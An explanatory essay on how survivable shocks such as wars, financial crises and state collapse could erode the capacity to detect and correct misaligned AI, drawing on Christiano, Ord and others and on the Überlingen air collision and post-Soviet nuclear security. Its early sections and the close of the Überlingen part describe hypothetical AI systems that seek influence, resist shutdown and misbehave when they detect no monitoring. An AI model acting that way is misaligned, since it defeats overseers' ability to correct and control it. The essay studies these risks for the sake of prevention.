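# How wars, pandemics, financial crises and AI misuse could weaken our ability to correct misaligned AI

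## The claim that a survivable shock can make AI failure unrecoverable

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI think the worst outcomes could come from two events in sequence, either of which people might have managed on its own. First, civilisation survives a war, a pandemic, a financial crisis or an attack. Later, an AI system begins to behave in ways nobody intended, and the people who would normally catch and repair the problem fail to do so because the earlier event took away their money, staff, authority or attention.

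The argument uses three terms. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from pure malfunction, in which a system just breaks. In their example of pure malfunction, early language models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what a certain rare string of text meant. A misaligned system may work very well while doing the wrong thing, which makes the failure harder to see.

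A *sub-catastrophic shock* is a war, pandemic, financial crisis or act of misuse that does great damage but that civilisation survives. It need not involve AI.

*Correction* means noticing an alignment failure, finding its cause, convincing those in charge, deciding what to do and doing it, all before the harm becomes irreversible. *Correction capacity* is the people, money, attention, information and legal powers needed to do this. The claim is that a shock can destroy enough of this capacity to make a repairable failure permanent.

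### Who carries out correction

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have the first responsibility for noticing AI failures. Their staff test each model before release and monitor how it behaves in use. Government bodies also test models, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as do independent groups such as Apollo. The law has begun to require some of this work. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 obliges frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control over an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate.

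Fewer people can find the cause of an AI failure, because outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the training records and usually the logs of what the model did.

Safety staff then have to convince their company's executives, who may have a release date to meet. Testers and companies have to convince officials, who may never have dealt with such a failure. Filing a legally required report is only the first step in convincing them.

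The decision about how to contain a misaligned AI belongs to executives at first, and to ministers and regulators where the law gives them the power. It gets harder as the measures become more drastic. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) sets out measures that range from closer monitoring, through cutting off networks, to shutting down the power supply, and he expects the more drastic ones to need national security authorisation. He also thinks that leaders will order a drastic shutdown more readily if they know that the country can bear it. A country that has just been through a war or a pandemic is less able to bear one.

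Acting against a misaligned model is simple if it runs only on computers its developer controls, since the developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it. If copies run elsewhere, responders may have to get access to data centres, networks, robots, factories and the electricity grid, which belong to many owners in many countries.

Gruetzemacher's own sequence follows the standard American one for computer-security incidents: detection, verification, response and recovery, with response split into containing the system and then removing the threat. It has no separate steps for persuading anyone or making the decision. That is reasonable in a manual for responders, but a government distracted by a shock is perhaps most likely to fail at those two steps, since a testing body could detect a problem and find that nobody with authority has time to listen.

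The five steps also depend on one another, so a shock can block correction by breaking one of them. For example, a failure won't be corrected if nobody notices it, or if nobody believes a correct diagnosis. A shock can also damage several steps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns about such combinations and recommends building backups, replacement capacity and procedures for running under degraded conditions before any crisis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes similar measures, such as designs that let humans keep critical functions going when AI systems fail.

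Gruetzemacher adopts that report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in resilience so that control can be regained in cases where that would now be impossible. The worry about shocks is that they make recovery impossible when it would otherwise have been extremely costly.

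### Christiano's period of heightened vulnerability

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument about AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, machine learning gets better at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people lose control of the things they actually care about. The second part discusses systems that gain influence for themselves, and the role of shocks.

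Christiano's essay starts from how developers train AI systems. Training tries out an enormous number of candidate behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Some candidates may tend to expand their own influence, and Christiano points out that these would score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. He does not know how often this would happen, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default, and the rest of the essay depends on it.

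Influence-seeking systems would be hard to weed out, since any test for good conduct rewards them for passing it. Policing them works only while the people or automated monitors doing it understand more than the systems do. Even so, correction would still work for a long time. Christiano imagines an automated company that runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system that resists when officials try to switch it off. In his scenario, people clean up after each failure while handing more and more of the economy and the state to automated systems, until society could no longer recover from a *correlated* automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

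Christiano thinks an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, mainly because "that would be the first moment that recovery is impossible".

People can recover from a simultaneous failure of AI systems if they can absorb and repair the disruption without those systems. In the early years, they could handle far more disruption than such a failure would cause. This margin shrinks as growing dependence on automation makes a failure more disruptive and as manual skills and old backups disappear. The margin changes little in an ordinary month, but a war or an attack on the power grid can shrink it within days. It is therefore likely to vanish for the first time during a shock, even though the slow trend caused most of the decline. A failure that would have been damaging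 but recoverable a month earlier would then be unrecoverable. If the war ends before a failure occurs, the margin opens again for a while.

More directly, the shock also puts automated systems into conditions unlike those they met in training, and a few of them go wrong. Their failures worsen the shock, which exposes more systems to unfamiliar conditions. Frightened people whose ordinary incentives have collapsed also make mistakes. Influence-seeking systems then face different incentives, because a system that turned against its operators would lose its position if people could still recover, but would keep whatever it had seized if they could not. Christiano takes the difference from an ordinary disaster to be that people are left with systems they probably cannot remove.

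Christiano's argument is reasoning without data, and it is narrower than the general two-stage claim because its shock and AI failure happen at about the same time. A shock could also do its damage years earlier, by emptying a budget or scattering a team of experts. Christiano does not treat the shock as necessary either. The same loss of control could happen quietly, for example when military leaders issue an order and find that the institution ignores it. In his account, a shock mostly affects when the failure becomes permanent, unless people would otherwise have used the extra time to reduce their dependence on AI or find the influence-seeking systems, in which case it could also affect whether the failure becomes permanent.

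### Shocks as damage to several defences at once

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the general concept, the existential risk factor, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* credits him with defining it as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor decreases that probability. Existential catastrophes include human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A common example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Ord later recalled that when he wrote the book, he had to argue that such a war could still happen.

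The definition covers anything that raises the odds, by any route. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, describes three layers of defence that a shock could weaken. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. The paper gives the probability that a given risk causes extinction as *p = c × g × e*, where *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then defeats resilience. Because the terms multiply, a shock that doubled all three would make extinction from that risk eight times as likely.

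On this account, risk factors are events or conditions that weaken the layers of defence. A regional war may hinder the international cooperation that many defences need, even if it never threatens the species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes on separate routes from those taking off. The attackers had unintentionally removed the precaution that would have prevented the collision.

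Correcting a misaligned AI mostly belongs to the response layer, because it begins once the system has started to misbehave. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities among the risks that grow in one large step, which leave few chances to respond even without a shock. If AI failures look like that, a shock that weakens the response layer makes little difference, because the response would have failed anyway. The claim therefore applies mainly to failures that unfold over weeks or years, when a working institution would have had time to step in.

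### Accounts in which AI does more of the damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the reverse order, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. Kasirzadeh calls this *accumulative* risk and contrasts it with *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system causes catastrophe in one abrupt event. In her example scenario, by 2040 AI-driven manipulation has ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical infrastructure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot respond jointly.

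In Kasirzadeh's account, AI causes both the weakening and, in the scenario, the triggering event, and no system needs to be misaligned. In the two-stage claim, an outside event may cause the weakening, and the misaligned system comes afterwards. Kasirzadeh allows that outside events could add to the strain, so both accounts could apply to the same decade.

She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that went global. This shows that damage can now spread further, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since the world got through COVID-19 and the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment.

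*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) gives the most general version of this claim. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces its victim's capacity to respond to it. Organised crime takes over a city this way, by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, which makes each further gain easier. The paper divides the capacity to respond into reasoning, coordination and implementation, which fit the steps of correcting misaligned AI fairly well. People need reasoning to notice a failure and find its cause, coordination to convince others and reach a decision, and implementation to act on that decision.

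A shock followed by an unrelated AI failure is not strictly a disempowerment spiral, because the shock does not feed on the weakness it causes. The paper on disempowerment spirals comes closer to describing this case when it observes that the loss of capacity is usually broad. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system, and people then die of infections that would otherwise have been minor. The paper suggests that collapse may come most easily when "one threat dramatically reduces our response capacity" and other threats escalate from there. It also claims that most existential risk would look something like a disempowerment spiral, with the caveat that it has no tight argument for this. It suggests that the critical threshold, after which the victim can no longer regain control, usually comes well before the worst harm. A government could therefore lose the ability to correct AI systems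 while daily life still looked normal.

Stix and colleagues give outside shocks almost no role in causing a loss of control. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. In their account, the trigger is a failure of the AI system itself, either misalignment or pure malfunction. They expect society to reach this state because competition rewards whoever gives capable systems more freedom to act, and they think most paths from there eventually end in a loss of control.

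That forecast depends heavily on the word "eventually." Given unlimited time, almost any recurring danger comes true, so the practical question is how long people can hold the danger in suspension. Stix and colleagues think people could do this with testing, monitoring, limits on what systems may do and emergency plans. These safeguards all need staff and money, so a shock that removed them could end the suspension with no change in the AI system. A war could also push governments to grant systems permissions they would have refused in peacetime.

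### Two doubts, and the choice of cases

Shocks can strengthen control as well as weaken it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also make it harder for malicious groups to operate. Christiano suspects that societies may not respond to AI at all without a warning shot, a limited disaster that prompts people to act against a larger one. A frightened legislature may approve inspectors and budgets that it refused the year before. Whether the damage from a shock outweighs the reform is an empirical question.

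The other doubt is that a shock may slow AI development itself. Training a frontier model takes a lot of capital, electricity and specialised chips, and a financial crisis or a war near the chip factories could cut the supply of all three. Christiano thinks that the problems he describes are worse when progress is fast, so a delay ought to help. But it helps only if the shock reduces AI development more than it reduces our capacity to correct AI. If a recession halves a company's safety team and cuts its training budget by a tenth, the company will be less able to correct its next model. A war might well speed up military AI while testing teams are short of staff.

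Nobody has observed the full sequence with AI, so the evidence here comes from eleven episodes that each contain part of it. Some come from aviation, nuclear security and public health, where institutions are older than in AI and people have had years to trace the consequences. The others concern AI directly, and several of them date from 2026. In nearly all eleven, an event took away safeguards, staff, money, attention or trust, and we can see the effect on at least one of the five steps. This selection favours episodes in which something broke, so we cannot use it to estimate how often shocks do such damage. For that reason, the last case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a crisis that left control stronger.

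## The Überlingen air collision of 2002: an ordinary error while safeguards were switched off

Late on 1 July 2002, above the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on board died, 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing. Neither aircraft had a technical fault. A controller in Zurich, whose centre managed that part of German airspace, noticed too late that the planes were on course to collide.

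Controllers sometimes make this mistake, and air traffic control has several safeguards to catch it. Most were missing that night, largely because technicians were upgrading the control centre's systems. A few hours of planned maintenance is a far smaller disruption than a war or a pandemic, but this case shows clearly how an ordinary error gets past missing safeguards. That is because recordings let Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstruct the night to the second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

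### The missing safeguards

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was changing how it divided the upper airspace, a job it expected to take six hours. At 21:13 (universal time, two hours behind local time), technicians began switching the controllers' screens to a fallback mode. The screens still showed every aircraft, but the system no longer matched new radar targets to their flight plans, so controllers had to label them by hand. Controllers also lost the visual conflict alert, which marks two aircraft about two minutes before they come too close. The BFU calculated that this alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, which was ample time to separate the aircraft.

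The controller didn't know that the alert wasn't working. The screen didn't show it, the briefing hadn't covered it, and the written notices about the work, which he hadn't read, didn't explain it either. He did remember that in fallback mode he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room heard it.

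At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The controller had refused when they first asked, but agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again and said that the job would take about 15 minutes and that there was a backup. The backup turned out to be faulty. It also could not receive calls that came in on the direct lines, and nobody had warned the neighbouring centres.

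The centre was also short-staffed. Two controllers were on duty, and one had gone to rest in a lounge at about 21:15. Skyguide had once rostered three controllers at night so that two could work while the third rested. After a staff shortage cut the number to two, controllers kept taking long breaks, and managers knew for years that one person was controlling the whole airspace at quiet times.

After the second controller left, a delayed Airbus that neither controller had expected approached the nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The remaining controller had to handle it from an adjacent workstation, with a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale, so he rolled his chair between the two. He tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen on the faulty backup line. An assistant knew there was a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk but didn't mention it. Skyguide had also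 assigned a technical expert to support the controller during the work, but nobody had told him, and he mistook the expert for another technician.

Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet. The German control centre at Karlsruhe had a working conflict alert, which went off at 21:33:24, about two minutes before the collision. Its controllers tried to call Zurich eleven times and got a busy signal, then a ringing tone. The Zurich controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. A call that went through at once might just have been in time for that, and a somewhat later one could still have prevented the collision. Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU thought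 a broadcast would probably have confused everyone.

Technicians restored the direct lines 55 seconds before the collision. Nobody told the controller, and he did not answer the four calls that then came in.

### Two opposite orders

Airliners also carry a last-resort collision avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of the ground. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft, predicts how close they will come and, if a collision threatens, orders one crew to climb and the other to descend.

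At 21:34:49 the controller finally saw the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Just as he finished, TCAS called for a climb in the Tupolev and a descent in the Boeing. The Boeing's pilot obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew had already started down. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and the commander replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his order, and both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet.

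Either order would probably have worked without the other. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. TCAS can reverse its orders during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, which the two descending aircraft never met.

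Once the controller saw the Tupolev going down, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but a call from the Airbus overlapped with their report and he didn't hear it. No automatic link sent TCAS instructions to controllers on the ground.

The Tupolev's crew also had poor guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules were no clearer, and the BFU recommended changing them to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

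### Active failures, latent conditions and degraded modes

The psychologist James Reason distinguished two kinds of contribution to a disaster. *Active failures* are errors and violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and controllers, and they take effect almost at once. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators leave in an organisation, which may do no harm for years until another event exposes them. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up.

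The BFU divided the causes in much the same way. The immediate causes were the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS. The systemic causes were the contradictory TCAS rules and managers' tolerance of nights with only one controller working. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* noted that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

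The BFU did not list the maintenance work as a cause, and it judged that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operation. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at Glasgow, reviewed the investigation for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004). He thought the investigators had paid too little attention to how Skyguide prepared for the work. He pointed out that two of the BFU's recommendations, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any cause it had listed.

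Both positions seem defensible. The fallback radar was adequate for a controller with time to look at it. But the maintenance also disabled the telephones, which left him without that time, and the alert that would have drawn his attention back to the screen. Skyguide's safety specialists might have spotted this combination, but nobody had told them about the work. I would therefore count the maintenance as a cause, although a second controller at the desk would probably have made it harmless.

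Engineers call this way of working a *degraded mode*, in which an organisation keeps providing its service while part of what it normally relies on is missing. *A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation* (Johnson and Shea, 2007) examines such periods in rail and air traffic accidents. It describes how staff trying to keep the service running develop workarounds and, over time, a culture of "making do". The reference entry *Degraded Modes of Operation* counts staff shortages as well as broken equipment, and adds that degraded modes should not endanger safety if someone has properly assessed the risk, which nobody had done at Zurich.

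Johnson's slides, *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, describe how equipment failures and staff shortages move an organisation from normal operation into a degraded mode, and how a trigger such as one person's error then moves it into an emergency. This is the two-stage claim on a small scale. The first stage can also be slow. Johnson describes how decaying taxiway signs, lost runway lighting and an outdated ground radar gradually left controllers with less support at Milan's Linate airport, where two aircraft collided on a runway in 2001.

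### Bhopal, and the objections to Reason's model

At Bhopal, the first stage lasted months. In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction released a cloud of gas that killed several thousand people. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. They had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. The flare tower, meant to burn off escaping gas, was out of service for repairs, and the scrubber that should have neutralised it was on standby.

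The company has always maintained that a worker let the water in deliberately, while most other accounts blame poor maintenance. The difference matters less because the safeguards were meant for either case. They may not have been enough, though, since the flare and the scrubber were probably too small for a release of that size. Refrigeration would at least have slowed the reaction and given people more time.

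Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has used Bhopal to criticise models like Reason's. The same cost cutting led to the failures of the safety devices there, so treating those failures as independent makes it look far too unlikely that all the devices would be out of action on the same night. The objection is stronger against the picture of cheese slices, in which holes seem to line up by bad luck, than against Reason himself, who traced many of the holes to management decisions. At Überlingen, only some of the failures shared a cause. One maintenance job removed the visual alert, the automatic labels and the main telephones, but the backup telephone had its own defect, and the second controller was resting because of an old custom.

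Critics also object that latent conditions look obvious only in hindsight. Every large organisation has understaffed shifts and unclear manuals, and investigators look for them after an accident. Skyguide had run nights with one controller for years without a collision, and an independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety problem.

However, the Swiss regulator and accident investigators had already questioned the practice of having one controller work a sector alone, after it led to two near misses at Zurich. Skyguide replied that the practice was common in other countries, and the two sides were still arguing on the night of the collision. Their dispute concerned daytime work, when a supervisor was supposed to keep watch, so the night shift had even less protection than the arrangement in dispute. The warning came before the collision, so it can't be dismissed as hindsight,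 although hindsight may explain why it now looks decisive.

Leveson's alternative, drawn from control theory, treats safety as keeping a system within certain limits. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on its understanding of the situation. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which is possible even if nothing has broken. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller and TCAS were both directing the same aircraft, and neither had any information about the other's instructions. The air traffic controller's understanding was wrong from the moment the Boeing began to descend. This describes the last minute better than a series of failed barriers does, since TCAS worked and the Tupolev's crew did what the air traffic controller asked.

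It also partly answers the objection about hindsight, because an analyst can draw such a diagram before anything goes wrong and look for missing feedback. But the analyst still has to decide what to include, and a diagram of normal operations at Zurich would have shown the telephones working.

### What carries over to AI oversight

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They note that a system containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. They also discuss how gradual degradation can end in a loss of control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight without the AI doing anything to undermine it.

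The Zurich control room suggests that oversight would lapse under strain partly because its loss is hard to notice. If the radar had failed, the centre would have had to stop accepting aircraft. Losing the conflict alert had no visible effect, because on an ordinary night the alert does nothing. Similarly, if an AI company in a financial crisis cuts the people who keep its model running, customers complain the same day, but if it cuts the people who read conversations flagged by its monitoring software, nobody outside may notice for months. Managers need not be reckless to make the second cut, and each such cut may come with a reasonable assurance that some backup exists.

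The BFU wanted workstations to show when the conflict alert was unavailable, and telephone systems to reroute calls automatically if the main system failed. Fairly direct equivalents for AI would be to notify everyone who relies on a monitor when it is off, and to give an outside testing body more than one way to reach someone who can restrict a model. Another equivalent might be to give the model fewer permissions until the monitor is back, much as controllers kept aircraft further apart in fallback mode. But at Zurich the wider spacing depended on the same overloaded controller who had lost his other safeguards, so a limit enforced by software would hold up better.

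Air traffic controllers had an exact definition of a dangerous situation that a computer could check, but nobody has one for misalignment. On the other hand, the Zurich controller had only minutes, while people might have weeks to notice that their monitoring of an AI system has lapsed.

The largest difference is that an aircraft does not react to the state of its overseers. The Tupolev and the Boeing would have been on the same courses with every safeguard working, so their conflict coincided with the maintenance by chance. A misaligned AI system might behave badly whenever it doesn't detect monitoring, in which case the lapse itself would cause the failure. Barrett and colleagues do not try to cover this, since they leave alignment out of their framework. If AI systems might behave this way, a company that has to switch off a monitor should tell its staff at once and keep the information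 from the model.

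## The Soviet collapse: nuclear materials and weapons scientists after the state failed

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the people guarding its nuclear materials were short of money, equipment and authority for most of a decade. The stocks they guarded included the two materials that can be used directly in a bomb, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, or several times as much highly enriched uranium. The National Academies' *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia* (1999) cited a US government estimate that Russia held about 150 tonnes of plutonium and 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Roughly half was in weapons, and the rest was at factories and institutes across the country, where more than 400 buildings needed better security.

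### Custody that relied on a police state

The Soviet system controlled people far more closely than it tracked material. The U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994), a secret cable sent that November and now partly declassified, describes ten closed cities where the most sensitive work took place. Each had between 45,000 and more than 100,000 residents and was at least 40 kilometres from the nearest open city. A guarded fence enclosed each city, including its farms and schools, and kept residents in as well as strangers out. Some people under 40 told the embassy that they had never left their city until a few years earlier.

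At the Soviet plutonium reactors, separate groups of workers loaded and unloaded the fuel, ran the reactor and processed the spent fuel. No group knew enough to work out how much plutonium should be produced, but they all knew that the KGB could. The KGB also watched the workers and their families, and colleagues who fell under suspicion sometimes disappeared. In return, nuclear workers had good pay and high standing. The Moscow Times reported that people used to call residents of the plutonium cities "chocolate eaters".

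The accounting, however, was poor, and the embassy called the procedures "almost non-existent". Staff kept most records by hand, and nobody could reconcile an inventory with the shipping receipts. Some factories reportedly held material off the books so that they could always meet their production quotas. The National Academies committee learned of one case in which staff had recorded highly enriched uranium as low-enriched uranium, which is useless for weapons.

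The designers chose this approach because they expected American spies and had little reason to fear theft by their own workers, who could hardly meet a foreigner or leave the country without the KGB noticing. Matthew Bunn of Harvard pointed out in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that a closed society could manage with lower security at the perimeter of its nuclear sites. Russian officials told Western visitors that their system had worked almost flawlessly for over 40 years.

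In James Reason's terms, the missing accounts were a latent condition, harmless while the police state remained in place. The embassy thought that changes in Russian society had raised the risk more than any decay of fences and locks had. The same fences gave much less protection once the people inside them could travel and meet buyers, and risked going hungry.

### After the money stopped

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The Ministry of Atomic Energy told its institutes to support themselves, and their managers gave low priority to anything that earned no income, including security. Private security firms hired away reliable guards. Pay often came months late, and a diplomatic source told The Moscow Times that top scientists earned an average of 300,000 roubles ($143).

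Many Russian officials understood the problem. President Yeltsin had set up a committee of ministries to look into it, and the official who led it told the U.S. Embassy in Moscow that money was the only question they had been unable to settle. The Ministry of Atomic Energy was harder to convince. The embassy thought the ministry's leaders felt they had to deny any security problem, because admitting one might force them to take scarce funds from their plans for new reactors. On this reading, the shortage of money gave a ministry that could have corrected the weakness a reason to deny it.

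Russia's 1998 financial crisis then hit a system that had only begun to recover. Some of the Interior Ministry troops who guarded nuclear sites lacked winter uniforms, pay and proper meals, and the National Academies committee heard reports of guards leaving their posts to look for food. Some institutes could not pay for the electricity and communications that their alarms needed. The US Department of Energy spent about $600,000 on emergency help that winter.

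### The thefts that came to light

William Potter and Elena Sokova, of the Monterey Institute's nonproliferation centre, compiled the most careful public list of thefts. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (the initials stand for the newly independent states), counted ten cases between 1992 and 1995 that involved weapons-usable material in worrying amounts or circumstances. These are the best known:

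| Case | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, near Moscow, 1992 | 1.5 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Police caught the thief during an unrelated investigation |
| Andreyeva Guba naval base, July 1993 | 1.8 kg of uranium, 36% enriched | Security forces discovered that fuel rods were missing |
| Sevmorput shipyard, Murmansk, November 1993 | 4.5 kg of uranium, 20% enriched | A suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer |
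| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g of plutonium-239, in mixed fuel | German police posed as customers |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg of uranium, 87.7% enriched | An anonymous caller told police about a parked car |

Desperate employees acting alone committed most of the thefts, and they had little idea how to sell what they took. At Podolsk, chemical engineer Leonid Smirnov smuggled out about 50 grams of uranium at a time for five months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Top Ten Cases of Nuclear Thefts Gone Wrong*, he kept it in a jar on his balcony and received three years' probation. The Sevmorput thieves crawled through a hole in the shipyard's fence. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that two of the three suspects were naval officers and that the group kept the fuel rods in a garage for months while looking for a buyer.

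Nobody confirmed where the Munich and Prague material came from, though Potter and Sokova thought both probably came from the nuclear institute at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. In June 1994, German police had bought less than a gram of uranium at Landshut with exactly the same enrichment as the Prague uranium, so one theft probably supplied the sellers at Landshut and Prague.

None of these hauls was enough for a bomb, but the way they were found is more worrying. Only one of the ten recoveries, in the Andreyeva Guba case, began with someone discovering that material was missing. In the others, police came across the material by accident, acted on a tip or caught the sellers looking for a buyer. Russia was detecting theft when thieves tried to sell the material, so it would miss those who did not openly seek a buyer.

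### Losses nobody caught

At Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, a war that followed the Soviet collapse hid the loss of nuclear material. A physics institute there listed about two kilograms of 90% enriched uranium in its 1992 inventory. Fighting between Georgia and its breakaway region of Abkhazia, where the institute stands, then kept inspectors out for five years. When a Russian team arrived in 1997, it found the institute abandoned and the uranium gone.

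Even the amount missing is in dispute. In 2001 a senior official of the institute put it at 655 grams and claimed the material had turned up in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was only his own laboratory's share, and that the whole institute might have held two kilograms or more. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged recovering it, and Georgia had not reported the loss to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

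Databases of stolen material disagree just as much. For 1993 to 2001, the agency's figures added up to 8.73 kilograms, while a database at Stanford listed more than 40. Potter and Sokova reached a total close to Stanford's, but only by including 18.5 kilograms that workers in the Chelyabinsk region allegedly tried and failed to steal in 1998. Some Russian researchers suspect that the local security service made up that plot to impress its headquarters.

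In its *Annual Report to Congress* (2011), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that smugglers had moved weapons-usable material undetected, and that Russia was "highly unlikely" to have recovered everything. It cited seizures in Georgia of about 170 grams in 2003, 100 grams in 2006 and 18 grams in 2010. The man arrested in 2003 was also implicated as the supplier of the 2010 batch. Material lost during a few years of poor security can therefore keep surfacing long after security is restored.

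### Asking the scientists

Scientists whose salaries had collapsed could also take weapons knowledge abroad. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they reported that about a fifth would consider working in a country that the US government regarded as a "rogue" state.

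The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a lecture in which Ball gave more detail. Of the scientists surveyed, 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Half the respondents had received Western research grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Among those with grants, 12% would consider such a move, against 25% of everyone else. Older scientists, women and people living around Moscow were less willing. Past work on weapons made no difference.

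Ball concluded that the aid programmes worked, but a single survey can't establish that. Western funders chose whom to pay, and a scientist with good contacts in Europe may be both more likely to win a grant and less tempted to work in North Korea. The State Department also funded the study to evaluate its own grants. However, people who had only Russian grants were more willing to go than people with Western ones, which supports Ball's conclusion. This suggests that foreign ties may have mattered as well as income, though it doesn't rule out selection by the funders.

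The sample's larger gap is that it missed the people who designed nuclear warheads, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. The survey also asked what scientists would consider doing, and considering a move is easier than making one.

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, found that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Less is known about the biological weapons scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had moved to countries that worried the Pentagon. One former laboratory director wrote in his memoirs that in March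 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

Expertise could also spread without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described "brain drain through training", in which foreigners came to Russian institutions to learn. In 1998 the Russian government shut down a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

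### The repair

In 1991 the US Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure or dismantle Soviet weapons and to keep weapons scientists in work. At the time, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had Soviet warheads on their territory. The United States pressed them to send the warheads to Russia, and they had done so by the end of 1996. The transfer left one government responsible for the whole arsenal, under a single military directorate, instead of four governments that were all short of money.

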